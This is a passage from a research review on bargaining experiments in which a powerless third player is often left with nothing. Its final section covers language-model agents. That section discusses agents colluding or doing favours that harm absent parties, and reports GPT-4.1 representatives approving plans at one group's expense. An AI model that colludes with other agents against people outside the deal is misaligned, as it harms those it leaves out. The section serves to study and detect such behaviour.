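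Schwaninger ran six sessions in Vienna in March 2018, with 24 students in each. Sixteen bargained and the other eight were dummies, who had no say, and everyone kept the same role for all 20 rounds. In each round, two bargainers had 72 points, worth about 10 euros, to divide among themselves and a dummy. They could send as many offers as they liked, but each offer was just three numbers, and they could not chat. After the first 30 seconds, either could accept the other's latest offer. If they had not agreed after two minutes, all three players got nothing.

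The bargainers changed partners every round, and in the last 15 rounds each met all the others in the session exactly once, so Schwaninger could see how the same person treated Z with 15 different partners. The dummies meanwhile bargained with each other for no money, so that nobody in the room could tell who had which role.

The students also made decisions alone. In one task, each student divided 72 points among themselves and two others, as in a dictator game with two recipients. In another, they could either give themselves and one other person 20 points each or choose an unequal alternative, such as 25 for themselves and 10 for the other. Half of the students did these tasks before the bargaining and half afterwards. The order did not significantly affect what the bargainers agreed.

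### Equal shares for the bargainers

Schwaninger's main results come from rounds 6 to 20, after the players had some practice. The bargainers reached agreement in 703 of these 720 negotiations. Z got nothing in 35% of the agreements, an equal share of 24 points in 24%, and half that, 12 points, in 10%, and she almost never got more than 24.

When the bargainers gave Z anything, they nearly always shared the cost by keeping equal amounts for themselves (429 of 456 agreements, or 94%). Across all agreements, they kept equal amounts 90.5% of the time, which implies a lower rate of about 84% when Z got nothing.

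Free offers also removed the proposer's advantage. In Güth and van Damme's game, the proposer kept nearly twice what he gave the responder. In Vienna, the player whose offer was accepted got 42.9% of the money on average, and the player who accepted it got 42.4%. Z's average share was about 15%, compared with 8% in the Dutch game under full information. The two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute this gap to the bargaining procedure.

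Students who decided alone gave each of their two recipients an average of 17.2% of the money, or about 12 of the 72 points, whereas pairs of bargainers gave Z about 11. The difference is small but statistically significant. It is also a little surprising. A lone dictator bears the full cost of every point a recipient gets, while two bargainers can split that cost, so one might have expected Z to get more from a pair.

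Schwaninger argues that joint decisions push outcomes to the extremes. But most of the students who decided alone also went to one extreme or the other, either keeping everything or splitting the money equally among all three players. Some of the polarisation in the agreements must therefore come from the people themselves rather than from deciding jointly.

Across rounds, the most and the least that Z got in an average bargainer's agreements differed by 21 points, close to the full distance between nothing and an equal share. Many people left Z with nothing in one round and gave her 24 points in another. A share of zero is therefore poor evidence of neglect in the strict sense, because a bargainer who agrees to it may care what Z gets and may have shared with her a few minutes earlier, when paired with a different partner.

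### Offers to pay for Z

The offers show the same reluctance to pay alone. In the 720 opening offers, no bargainer proposed to pay more than the partner for Z's share. The students then made 2,288 counteroffers, of which 890 would have raised Z's share. In 57% of those 890, the bargainer suggested that both give up the same amount, and in 39% that the partner give up more. Only 31 (3.5%) would have cost the bargainer who made them more than the partner, and 21 of these merely evened out an earlier offer that had favoured that bargainer. In the other ten, the bargainer volunteered to end up with less than the partner to raise Z's share.

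A bargainer who wanted Z to have more and did not mind paying for it had little to lose by making such an offer, since a selfish partner would have gladly accepted it. Yet these offers were very rare, which suggests that bargainers who cared about Z also cared about not falling behind their partners.

### What two free bargainers should agree on

To predict the agreements, Schwaninger used a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. The *Nash bargaining solution* looks at how much each bargainer gains from a deal compared with having no deal, and picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. For bargainers A and B, a division y and the no-deal outcome d, it maximises

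[u_A(y) − u_A(d)] · [u_B(y) − u_B(d)].

Nash derived the rule from four requirements: the bargainers leave no joint gain unused, the rule treats them alike if their positions are alike, the units of utility don't affect the outcome, and removing an option they would not have chosen doesn't affect it either.

Suppose first that A and B care only about their own money and have v points to divide. If they fail to agree, each gets 0, so the rule maximises y_A · y_B. Any point that goes to Z could go to A or B instead and raise the product, so Z gets nothing. That leaves y_B = v − y_A, and the product y_A(v − y_A) is largest when y_A is v/2. The solution is (v/2, v/2, 0), or (36, 36, 0) in Schwaninger's game. A and B would agree on the same division if Z were not there.

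Since Z got something in 65% of the agreements, many of the bargainers must have cared about more than their own earnings. Schwaninger therefore added inequality aversion to the players' utilities. In the Fehr-Schmidt version, a player loses α/2 for every point she is behind another player and β/2 for every point she is ahead.

### Why neither gives alone

Suppose that A and B have equal shares and Z has less. If A gives Z one of her own points and B gives nothing, three things happen to A's utility:

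- She has one point less, which lowers it by 1.
- She is now one point behind B, which lowers it by α/2.
- Her lead over Z shrinks by two points, which raises it by β.

The total change is −1 − α/2 + β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, so this is always negative, even if A doesn't mind being behind B at all. A bargainer with Fehr-Schmidt preferences will therefore never pay for Z's share unless the other bargainer also contributes.

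If A and B each give up a point, Z gains two. A has one point less, stays level with B, and sees her lead over Z shrink by three points. Her utility changes by

−1 + 1.5β,

which is positive if β exceeds 2/3. This is also the threshold for a lone proposer who holds the responder's share constant. For a bargainer with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, giving alone costs 0.65 units of utility, while giving together costs only 0.1. With a β of 0.7, giving alone would still cost 0.55, but giving together would raise her utility by 0.05.

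Both bargainers need a β above 2/3 to want to give together. If either can refuse to match the other's contribution, the less generous one sets Z's share. A bargainer who wants (24, 24, 24) cannot get it if her partner insists on (36, 36, 0), and she won't make up the difference herself.

The model does not explain every offer. If the bargainers start from equal shares and B alone gives Z a point, A's lead over Z shrinks by one but her lead over B grows by one. These effects cancel out, so in the model A gains nothing by asking B to do this. Yet 39% of the counteroffers that would have raised Z's share asked the partner alone to give the points. Some of these may have corrected offers in which the partner kept too much, and others may have been ordinary haggling.

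### When the more generous bargainer gets her way

Declining to match is also risky, because the other bargainer may refuse the deal and leave everyone with nothing. The Nash solution accounts for this risk, so the less generous bargainer does not always win.

When A and B keep equal shares, a Fehr-Schmidt bargainer's utility is 36 − 18β at (36, 36, 0) and 24 at (24, 24, 24). The table shows the Nash solution for four pairs of bargainers. Schwaninger uses the first and third pairs to illustrate the model.

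| β of A | β of B | Product at (36, 36, 0) | Product at (24, 24, 24) | What Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 653 | 576 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 578 | 576 | About 11 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 552 | 576 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 635 | 576 | 0 |

In the first three rows, A would rather leave Z out and B would rather include her. A gets a utility of 27.9 from (36, 36, 0), and moving to the three-way split lowers it by 14%, to 24. If B's β is 0.70, the move raises B's utility by less than 3%, from 23.4 to 24, and A prevails. If B's β is 0.90, it raises B's utility by 21%, from 19.8 to 24, and B prevails. Someone who dislikes the unequal deal that much would lose relatively little without a deal, so she can hold out for the three-way split.

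For most of the possible pairs, Z gets either nothing or an equal share. Compromises occur only in a narrow range. One is in the second row, where the product reaches its maximum of 580 at about (30.7, 30.7, 10.6).

The solution assumes that A and B know each other's preferences. Schwaninger suggests that they learn these from each other's offers, which is plausible after a few exchanges, though they could also bluff. More than half of the agreements came in the last ten seconds, and Schwaninger thinks bargainers who disagreed about Z tended to wait for the other to give in.

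Generous and selfish bargainers were about equally likely to be the one who accepted the final offer. Both bargainers' solo gifts helped predict Z's share, but the gift of the person who made the final offer counted about three times as much as the accepter's. This pattern would not arise if the less generous person simply decided Z's share.

In agreements that took more than one offer, the first offer also predicted Z's final share. Each extra point for her in the first offer was associated with about a third of a point more in the final agreement, after Schwaninger controlled for how much each bargainer gave when deciding alone. He interprets this as an anchoring effect, meaning that the first offer pulls later ones towards it. The first offer may also reflect preferences that a bargainer's single solo decision didn't capture, in which case it would predict the result without causing it.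 More generous people made more of the first offers, which would help Z if the anchoring effect is real.

### A rival prediction

ERC, in which players care about their own share of the total but not about how the others divide the rest, predicts a different split. In the version Schwaninger uses, each bargainer takes the amount they would most like to have, and Z gets what is left, as long as the two amounts add up to less than the total. If A would most like 26 points and B would most like 40, they agree on 26 for A, 40 for B and 6 for Z. A does not mind that B has more, because 26 points is close to a third of the total. ERC therefore predicts that generous people will end up with much less than selfish partners, but in Vienna they almost always got the same amount.

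Schwaninger fitted each model to the amounts Z received by estimating one number for each bargainer. The Fehr-Schmidt version accounted for 79% of the variation and the ERC version for 69%. When he fitted both to randomly generated agreements, ERC came closer, which suggests it is the more flexible model. That makes its lower score on the real agreements stronger evidence against it. A simpler model accounted for only 10%. In that model, players compare themselves with the average, but their dislike of inequality doesn't grow faster as the gap widens.

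The 79% overstates how well one could predict a new negotiation, because Schwaninger estimated the bargainers' preferences from the same agreements that he then explained. As an independent check, the estimates correlated moderately with the solo decisions (0.40 with what people gave as lone dictators and 0.31 with their choices in the other task when they stood to be ahead). Schwaninger could not predict the bargaining directly from the solo decisions. The model is better at showing how one person's very different agreements can be consistent than at predicting what that person will do.

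### Consensus, a boss, or an average

In Schwaninger's game, bargainers may hold back because they don't want to end up with less than their partners. In *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics*, Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2007) removed that worry by fixing the division between the two active players. Their game represents a firm whose production harms an outsider. The two insiders choose an amount y, from 0 to 10 euros, to spend on reducing the harm, and each gets half of the remaining 10 − y. The outsider is a dummy, a player with no move. She loses 6 euros if the insiders spend nothing, and each euro they spend raises her payoff by 1.20 euros, up to y = 6, where she gains 1.20 euros overall.

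Each euro of spending costs an insider 50 cents and narrows her gap with the outsider by 1.70 euros. A Fehr-Schmidt insider's utility changes by −0.5 + 0.85β, so she wants to spend if β exceeds about 0.59. This threshold is lower than in Schwaninger's game because the outsider gains more than the insiders lose.

The experiment had 192 students in Strasbourg. In half of the groups, the insiders exchanged proposals until they agreed. In the other half, one insider was the boss and set y, and the other could only accept it or quit, which left everyone with nothing. Half of each kind could also chat with each other in writing. These are the outsider's average losses, with 16 groups in each cell:

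| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | €4.28 | €4.80 |
| Boss | €3.90 | €2.33 |

Without chat, it made no significant difference whether the insiders had to agree or one of them was the boss. With chat, the outsider did much worse under consensus. Fifteen of the 16 consensus groups chose a plan that harmed her, compared with 8 of the 16 groups with a boss. Ten of the consensus groups spent nothing on her. Since the insiders always earned the same, neither could have held back for fear of earning less than the other.

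One of Ellman and Pezanis-Christou's two explanations is that each insider feels less responsible when they decide together. In the consensus groups without chat, the kinder insider, who had proposed to spend more, gave way more. On average, the agreement ended up 70% of the way from her opening proposal to the other insider's. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou think she could tell herself that the other had insisted on being unkind. Schwaninger did not find that generous people were more likely to accept the final offer, but a bargainer can also give way by lowering her own offer. The evidence from Strasbourg is thin because it comes from about a dozen groups.

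The other explanation is that talking as equals brings the insiders closer together at the outsider's expense. Thirteen of the consensus groups that could chat did so. In six, the insiders used "we" to mean only themselves and drew no distinction between their interests. All six spent nothing on the outsider, compared with only two of the other seven. The friendly tone may have made the insiders more selfish, or two people who already wanted the same profitable plan may have found it easy to be friendly.

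In the published version, *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics* (2010), the two researchers added a third procedure, which implements the average of the insiders' proposals. The outsider did better under averaging than under consensus or a boss. They again attribute the difference to responsibility, which consensus spreads across the insiders as they bargain.

Simple arithmetic could also explain part of it. If one insider proposes to spend 6 euros and the other proposes 0, averaging gives 3, even if the second insider objects. Under consensus, the second insider would have to agree to spend those 3 euros. Averaging lets the more generous insider help the outsider without permission, but it also stops her from insisting on the full amount.

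### Several people who can each give

When several dictators give to the same recipient independently, none of them needs the others' agreement. Panchanathan, Frankenhuis and Silk (2013), in *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game*, found that when there were more dictators, each gave less and the recipient received less in total. Both results held when the dictators could make their gifts depend on what the others gave, and when they could communicate.

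Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, also found that people give less when others could help, but in their experiment the recipient ended up better off. Both results are possible because the recipient receives the sum of the gifts, so her total depends on how much less each person gives. If one person alone would give 20 points, two people who give 14 each leave her with 28, while two who give 8 each leave her with 16.

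Some results of the first experiment don't fit the Fehr-Schmidt model well. According to Schwaninger, 51% of the participants gave the same amount whatever the other dictator gave, 36% gave more when the other gave less, and only 13% gave more when the other gave more. The 36% were willing to end up with less than a selfish fellow dictator. Under the model, nobody would do this. But when dictators could talk and had to keep their promises, they kept equal amounts in 75% of their agreements.

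People therefore seem more willing to pay alone when they decide separately than when they face each other's offers. A bargainer who offers to pay the whole cost may feel exploited, having been asked to do so or having let a partner off, whereas a lone giver who makes up for someone else's stinginess concedes nothing to that person. Schwaninger similarly concludes that free bargaining strengthens people's dislike of having less than others. He also describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues that fits this view. One of two players suggested how much each should donate, and donations were more likely when the suggested amounts were equal than when the player making the suggestion was to pay less.

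The evidence is mixed on whether teams that make one joint gift give more than individuals. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou contrast an experiment by Cason and Mui, in which groups gave more, with one by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which groups gave less. The groups met face to face only in the first experiment, so their members may have cared more about looking generous to each other. Schwaninger concludes from these and later studies that there is no robust difference between teams and individuals. In team dictator games, the members usually earn the same amount by design, so these experiments provide little evidence about bargaining in which one person could earn less than the other.

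### How two fair people can leave a third with nothing

In the last row of the earlier table, both people have a β of 0.6. Either of them, alone with Z, would split 72 points equally.

When the same two people decide together, they agree on (36, 36, 0), which gives each of them a utility of 25.2, compared with 24 from the three-way split. Their preferences are the same as before, but each now compares herself with two people instead of one, and half the weight she puts on equality goes to her partner, who already has as much as she does. The other half isn't enough to make her give up a point for Z, even if her partner gives one up too.

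Neither bargainer wishes Z any harm. If the experimenter gave Z an extra point, each of them would be better off by 0.3. They also treat each other with perfect fairness, and neither has any reason to complain about the other. Only Z has a complaint, and she cannot make or refuse an offer.

Suppose the rules give the two bargainers equal amounts, as in the Strasbourg experiment, and each proposes only the share they would most like Z to have. If both have a β of 0.6, both would propose nothing, so averaging their proposals would not help Z. Averaging could help when the two disagree. In the first row of the table, A would propose nothing for Z, and B, whose β is 0.70, would propose 24 points. The average gives Z 12 points, while the Nash solution gives her nothing.

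## What a voice or a small amount of power changes

A dummy's share may not rise steadily as her power grows from none to a full veto. Researchers have tested this mostly in two-player games, where they can weaken the responder's veto by degrees. In those games, a recipient with no power at all can do better than one with very little.

### Weakening the veto by degrees

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, varied how much a rejection reduces the payoffs in the two-player ultimatum game. If the responder (Y) rejects the proposed split (x, y), the proposer (X) gets δx and Y gets δy, where δ is between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, both players get nothing after a rejection, as in the ordinary ultimatum game, and when δ is 1, a rejection changes nothing, so X is in effect a dictator. If X proposes (70, 30) and δ is 0.8, a rejection leaves X with 56 and Y with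 24, so Y can reduce X's payoff by 14 points.

Suleiman found that both players' behaviour and beliefs changed systematically with δ. If the players cared only about money, any δ below 1 would lead to the same result. Y would lose money by rejecting any positive offer, so she would accept it, and X would keep nearly everything.

Fear of rejection can explain why X's offers depend on δ. If Y accepts an offer of y with probability q(y), X earns on average

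x · [δ + (1 − δ) · q(y)].

The table shows these earnings for a pot of 100, using invented acceptance rates. Y accepts 50 every time, 30 six times in ten, and 10 twice in ten.

| δ | X offers 50 | X offers 30 | X offers 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 67 | 83 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

A selfish X offers half when Y has a full veto, 30 when her rejection destroys half the money, and 10 when it destroys a tenth. He has no reason to become more generous when she loses her last bit of power.

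The responders' behaviour is harder to explain. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder who is behind gets a utility of y − α(x − y) if she accepts and δ times that if she rejects. She therefore rejects whenever this utility is negative, whether rejection destroys all the money or a tenth of it. In ERC, rejecting at any δ above 0 reduces her payoff without changing her share of the total, so she accepts. Neither model, in this simple form, predicts a gradual change in responders' behaviour as δ rises.

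Güth and Kocher read Suleiman's results as showing that even a weakened veto is enough to produce fair outcomes. If so, a responder can lose some of her power and still receive almost as much money.

Not every proposer takes advantage of a weaker responder. Van Dijk and colleagues had 108 students in Maastricht divide 100 chips that were worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. The more selfish students, or proselfs, offered an average of 58 chips to a responder who knew about the difference and 43 to one who did not. Prosocials, who tend to favour equal outcomes and a large total, offered 59 and 56, a difference that could be due to chance. The students learned only afterwards that some of them would be paid, so they may have made fewer selfish offers than they would have for real money. The researchers concluded that mainly proselfs use fairness strategically, based partly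 on a second experiment in which the responder had little power to harm the proposer.

A veto can also be weak because using it harms the person who holds it. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014), pairs of students in Zurich divided a tedious online job of 300 additions. If the responder rejected the proposed division, the job doubled to 600. In the version with a "weak" responder, rejecting always gave her more work than accepting. Suppose the proposer offered to do 30 additions and leave her 270. Rejecting would raise his work by 240 additions, to 270, but it would also raise hers by 60, to 330.

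Proposers made the most self-serving offers more often to these responders than to responders who gained by rejecting. But the amount participants donated to the Red Cross did not vary with power. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that power changes how people bargain without changing how much they care about others. The donations are an indirect test, because people may feel responsible for a particular person who depends on them without becoming more charitable in general. The experiment also had only 98 completed games, and none of its responders was powerless.

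### Little power and none

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) compared recipients who had little power with recipients who had none. In a modified ultimatum game, proposers offered less as their power over the recipient grew, but offers rose again when the recipient was completely powerless.

Fear of rejection cannot explain this rise, because a proposer has no reason to fear a powerless recipient. Aversion to inequality cannot explain it either. A Fehr-Schmidt proposer has the same reasons to give to a weak recipient as to a powerless one, plus a slight fear of rejection, so he should never give the weak recipient less.

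Handgraaf and colleagues argue that proposers see a recipient with a little power as an opponent and think about how much they can get away with, but feel responsible for a recipient who has no power. They found that this feeling statistically accounted for the higher offers to powerless recipients. That supports their explanation but does not settle it. Experimenters can assign power at random but can only measure feelings, and proposers who have just been generous may describe themselves as responsible because of it.

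The recipients did not predict this. They expected to earn more with more power and especially wanted to avoid having none. Handgraaf and colleagues call this an empathy gap, because the recipients failed to imagine how their helplessness would look to the other player.

Wanting some power can still be sensible for a recipient who doesn't know whom she will meet. A small veto protects her against selfish proposers, but it also leads responsible proposers to treat her as an opponent. Suppose, hypothetically, that responsible proposers give 40 points to a helpless recipient and 20 to a weak one, while selfish proposers give 0 and 15. If half of the proposers are responsible, a helpless recipient averages 20 points and a weak one 17.5. If only 40% are responsible, the averages are 16 and 17. In both cases, the weak recipient always gets at least 15 points, while the helpless one sometimes gets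 nothing.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that powerlessness always leads to neglect. But it compares recipients with no power to recipients with little power, so it doesn't show that having no power is as good as having a full veto.

### When someone else must be satisfied

The dummy (Z) in Güth and van Damme's game had no power over the outcome, and she got only about 8% of the money even when Y could see all the shares. This suggests that helplessness does not always make proposers feel responsible.

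One possible reason is that Y's claim leaves less for Z. Suppose X would give a helpless recipient 30% of the money if the two of them were alone, or 36 of 120 points. If he must first pay Y 40 points for her agreement, he has 80 left, and 30% of that is still 24. Z actually got about 10. Paying Y can therefore explain part of a fall in Z's share, but not a fall this large unless X would have given Z little even without Y.

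Handgraaf and colleagues' explanation suggests another reason. In their game, a proposer who faced a powerless recipient had nobody to bargain with, so he could stop thinking of the situation as a bargain. When Y is present, X still has to work out what she will accept. Z may be as helpless as that recipient, but X is thinking about a negotiation that doesn't include her. He can also tell himself that Y shares the responsibility, since she could have refused the deal.

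Schwaninger's results are some evidence that a sense of responsibility could survive in a group of three. In Vienna, pairs of bargainers gave their one dummy only slightly less than students deciding alone gave each of two powerless recipients. But these bargainers could negotiate freely, whereas Güth and van Damme's proposers made a single offer.

None of these comparisons tests the responsibility explanation directly, because Z has no power in any of them. Handgraaf and colleagues compared having a little power with having none. To find out whether their finding holds among three people, an experimenter would have to give some of the dummies a little power and see whether they did worse than those with none.

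### A player who contributes nothing but can talk

Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, gave the third player a voice. Their experiment in Zurich had 144 students, 36 in each of four treatments. In every round, three players had five minutes to decide who would join a group and how to divide its points, and they could write anything in a shared chat.

One treatment tested the dummy axiom, by which a player who adds nothing to any group should get nothing. Two of the players could earn 100 points together, and the third added nothing. The rules nevertheless gave her several powers:

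- She could write in the chat, and since there were no private messages, the other two could not discuss leaving her out without her reading it.
- She could propose as many divisions as she liked.
- A deal that included her needed her consent.

She could not stop the other two from agreeing to divide all 100 points without her, so she is a dummy in the sense used in cooperative game theory. Laboratory experiments use the word for a player who has no moves, and she has some.

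She also had some brief leverage at the end of each round, because players could change their choices until the five minutes were up. A dummy who had accepted (34, 33, 33) could withdraw in the last second, too late for the others to switch to a deal without her, and leave everyone with nothing. Negotiations very rarely broke down, so few dummies can have done this, though the other players may have thought of the possibility.

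The axiom predicts that the dummy gets nothing. She got about 20 points on average. She received something in 48 of the 60 negotiations, so she averaged about 25 in those. An equal split was the most common outcome. This happened even though the students had partly earned their roles, since those who did badly on an earlier task were more likely to become the dummy.

The students also took turns as the dummy, so they may have been generous in the hope of similar treatment later. The dummy's share was practically the same in the last round, when generosity could no longer be returned, as in earlier rounds. That makes this motive less likely, but it doesn't rule out sympathy from students who had been the dummy a few minutes earlier.

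At the end, Lu and Stancsics asked the students whether a player who never increases a group's budget should get nothing. Opinions were divided, but a large share disagreed, especially in the treatment with the dummy. Yet the students strongly supported the statement that two players who could earn a certain amount without the third should together get at least that amount, which in the dummy's game means all 100 points for the two productive players and none for the dummy. Lu and Stancsics suspect that some students misunderstood the statements, and they found surprisingly little connection between students' answers and the divisions they had proposed, so the bargaining is better evidence against the axiom than the survey is.

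### Becoming easier to leave out

In the other three treatments, Lu and Stancsics varied how much the players needed each other. One player, whom they call the big player, was indispensable. All three players together could earn 100 points, while the big player and one small player could earn 10, 30 or 90, depending on the treatment. The more such a pair could earn, the more easily the big player could do without one of the small players.

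The table compares the big player's average payoff with two predictions from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value and the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the division of the payoff that makes the smallest margin by which any possible group gets more than it could earn on its own as large as possible.

| Value of a two-player group | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
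| 10 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 35 |
| 90 | 63 | 90 | 41 |

The small players lost almost nothing when the points a pair could earn rose from 10 to 30. A pair that earns 30 points can give each member 15, which is less than each would get from an equal three-way split of 100, so a threat to leave someone out isn't credible. At 90 points, each member can get 45, and the threat becomes credible. Even then, the small players did not let the big player take more than 50 points when all three made a deal. The big player got more than that only in deals that left one of them out.

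When a pair was worth 90 points, the small players averaged roughly 25 to 30 points each, including those who got nothing. The dummy, whom the others needed even less, averaged 20. The weakest player therefore did worst, with no sign of the extra generosity towards the powerless that Handgraaf and colleagues found. But the two treatments differ in more than the weakest player's power. The dummy faced two people who needed each other, whereas a small player faced one indispensable person and a rival. The dummy could also speak and refuse, so she may not have looked helpless enough for others to feel responsible for her.

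### Stake, voice and veto taken separately

The recipient in a dictator game has a stake in the outcome but usually no voice or power, and people still give her something. A stake alone is therefore enough to get her some money, at least when one person decides and has nobody else to satisfy.

Suleiman's game is good for studying the veto because Y can say yes or no at every value of δ. Raising δ reduces her leverage, but she keeps her voice as long as X hears her answer. Another two-player design, the Yes/No game, keeps the veto at full strength but doesn't let Y see the offer. Güth and Kocher report that offers in this game were lower than in the ultimatum game but higher than dictators' gifts. A veto thus seems to lose some, but not all, of its value when its holder doesn't know the offer.

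How much Y loses by using a veto also matters. When Y rejects an offer in Suleiman's game, X always loses x/y times as much as Y does, whatever δ is. Güth and Kocher describe experiments by Fellner and Güth that vary this ratio, from games in which only Y loses her share to games in which only X does. They conclude that responders who cannot punish X at all can still expect some generosity, but that how much X loses for each point Y gives up can be crucial.

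There is less evidence about voice. According to the 2026 review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, people are most likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game and least likely in the impunity game, where a refusal costs Y her share but leaves X with his. People apparently make little use of a voice that costs them money and doesn't affect what X gets.

Letting players talk freely may have a larger effect. Lu and Stancsics cite a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth, which also had one indispensable player and two others. The indispensable player earned less when the players could communicate more. In Zurich, players used arguments about fairness somewhat more often in the two treatments with the most unequal positions. One student wrote in the chat that without it, people could be egoists and nobody would call them out.

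The closest comparison for the dummy is between the Zurich experiment and Schwaninger's in Vienna. In Zurich, where she could talk and make proposals, she averaged 20% of the money and got nothing in 20% of the negotiations. In Vienna, where she could do neither, she averaged about 15% and got nothing in 35% of the agreements. Her voice may account for the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The Zurich students took turns as the dummy, while those in Vienna kept their roles for all 20 rounds. The Zurich dummy also had some power, because deals that included her needed her consent. The active players in Zurich could talk too, but in Ellman and Pezanis-Christou's experiment, chat between two insiders who had to agree did not help a silent outsider, so if talking helps the third player, it may be because she takes part.

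None of these experiments gives Z one power at a time in a three-person ultimatum game while leaving Y's power alone. Bäker and colleagues came close in the variant that let the dummy refuse her own share, but there the responder could refuse only her own share too, so the powers of both players changed. A cleaner experiment would keep Güth and van Damme's rules, let Y see all three shares, and compare four kinds of Z:

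- one who can do nothing;
- one who can send X and Y a message before X makes his proposal;
- one who can refuse her own share, which then disappears, while X and Y keep theirs;
- one whose refusal cuts all three shares by a tenth.

A selfish X would give the Z who can cost him a little money at least as much as the silent Z. If Handgraaf and colleagues' explanation carries over to three people, X would give her less than the silent Z, because she would have become someone to bargain with. Comparing the silent Z with the Z who can only send a message would show whether a voice helps without any power.

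## How language models treat a player who cannot act

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and companies now use such models as agents that negotiate for their customers. Researchers have had them play many of the economists' games, usually without a dummy (Z), and several models share the money about equally. That result is hard to interpret because two agents can treat each other as equals and still leave Z with nothing. For example, two agents dividing 120 points with Z could agree on (60, 60, 0) or (40, 40, 40). The agents get equal shares either way, so one has to look at Z's share to see whether they kept everything for themselves.

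### Collusion and neglect

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test ways to get language-model agents to cooperate. They warn that cooperation can be bad for society if the cooperating agents disregard everybody else, and they give collusion as an example. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) sets out a common definition of collusion, which requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and at least one victim.

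Whether (60, 60, 0) harms Z depends on what we compare it with. Z gets nothing if X and Y fail to agree, so the deal leaves her no worse off than no deal, but she gets 40 points less than in an equal split. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by giving Z something to lose. Suppose she starts with 30 points, and X and Y choose between a deal that gives them 50 each and lets her keep all 30, and a deal that gives them 60 each but takes 20 points from her.

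*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, compares the average regret of agents in a coalition with that of agents outside it. Regret is how far an agent falls short of a benchmark. If the benchmark is an equal split, a division of (60, 60, 0) gives X and Y a regret of −20 each and Z a regret of 40. These figures show who gained and who lost, but not whether X and Y intended that result.

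The models may not have known what the deal did to Z. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that language-model agents sometimes did each other favours that harmed an absent team, but by default the agents had no information about the harm. A test of how agents treat Z therefore has to show them what she gets.

### A minimal test

Five versions of the three-person game would be enough to separate the main hypotheses. Shares can be zero in all of them.

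- **Visible:** X makes a proposal, and Y sees all three shares before accepting or rejecting.
- **Hidden:** Y sees only its own share.
- **Veto:** Y and Z both see all the shares, and either can reject.
- **Solo:** X divides the money alone, and nobody can reject.
- **Joint:** X and Y can both make offers and must agree on one.

The table gives the share that Z should get in each version.

| What drives the model | Visible | Hidden | Veto | Solo | Joint |
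|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity to everyone | A third | A third | A third | A third | A third |
| Other players' leverage | Little | Little | As much as Y | Nothing | Nothing |
| Looking fair to Y | Up to a third | Little | Up to a third | Little | Up to a third |
| Loyalty to whoever it bargains with | Little | Little | A third | A third | Little |

Every row predicts that Z does well when she has a veto, so the veto version is informative only when compared with the visible one. The hidden version tests whether X is generous or only wants to look fair, a test that the Dutch proposers failed. The solo version distinguishes an agent that responds only to leverage from one that would share with Z if it had no partner to please. Y's leverage can also raise Z's share in the visible version if X expects Y to reject proposals that leave Z out, so the experimenter needs Y's answers as well.

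Those answers are easy to collect from a language model. An experimenter can ask it about every possible proposal hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers have no influence. She can then test directly whether Y neglects Z in the strict sense.

A model might also divide any sum by the number of people in the story, which would make it look generous in all five versions. To test for this, the experimenter can tell X that Z already has 60 points from elsewhere. The division (60, 60, 0), which looked like neglect before, then leaves everyone with 60 points. A model that still proposes (40, 40, 40) leaves Z with 100 points and is probably dividing by habit.

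Copies of one model share the same habits, so the experimenter shouldn't fill every role with copies. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of a collective-risk game, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) also tested a model with scripted partners and with a different model. In the three-person game, a scripted Y that rejects any proposal giving Z less than 30 points would show whether X looks after Z when neglecting her leads to rejection.

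Several searches of research preprints in 2026 found no study that ran Güth and van Damme's game with language models, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from three-party voting games and from games in which the model faces one recipient who may or may not have a veto.

### Three groups and a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives and instructed each to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In this game, a plan clearly harms any group it pays less than the fallback.

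In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game offered eight plans, only one of which made all three groups better off. Ali ran every game under majority rule and under unanimity, with two versions of the messages between representatives, for a total of 24 final votes under each rule.

| Rule | Plans that passed | Passed at one group's expense | Passed with all three gaining |
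|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

Under majority rule, two representatives approved 15 plans that made the third group lose points. Ali found that requiring a third vote would have blocked all of them, so each must have passed with exactly two. In six other games, where the groups' interests were aligned, the best plan passed every time, whether it needed two votes or three.

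Requiring unanimity protected the weakest group by stopping deals, because any group could veto a plan and keep its fallback. In 22 of the 24 votes, all three groups ended up with the fallback, even though one of the available plans would have helped them all. The two representatives who made counteroffers never suggested that plan under unanimity, and the one who set the agenda put it to a final vote only twice.

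The second study suggests that part of the trouble was poor strategy. Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and required unanimity throughout. Each game had four plans, including the fallback. The representative whose group stood to lose first made a public request for a plan. In one game the payoffs were as follows:

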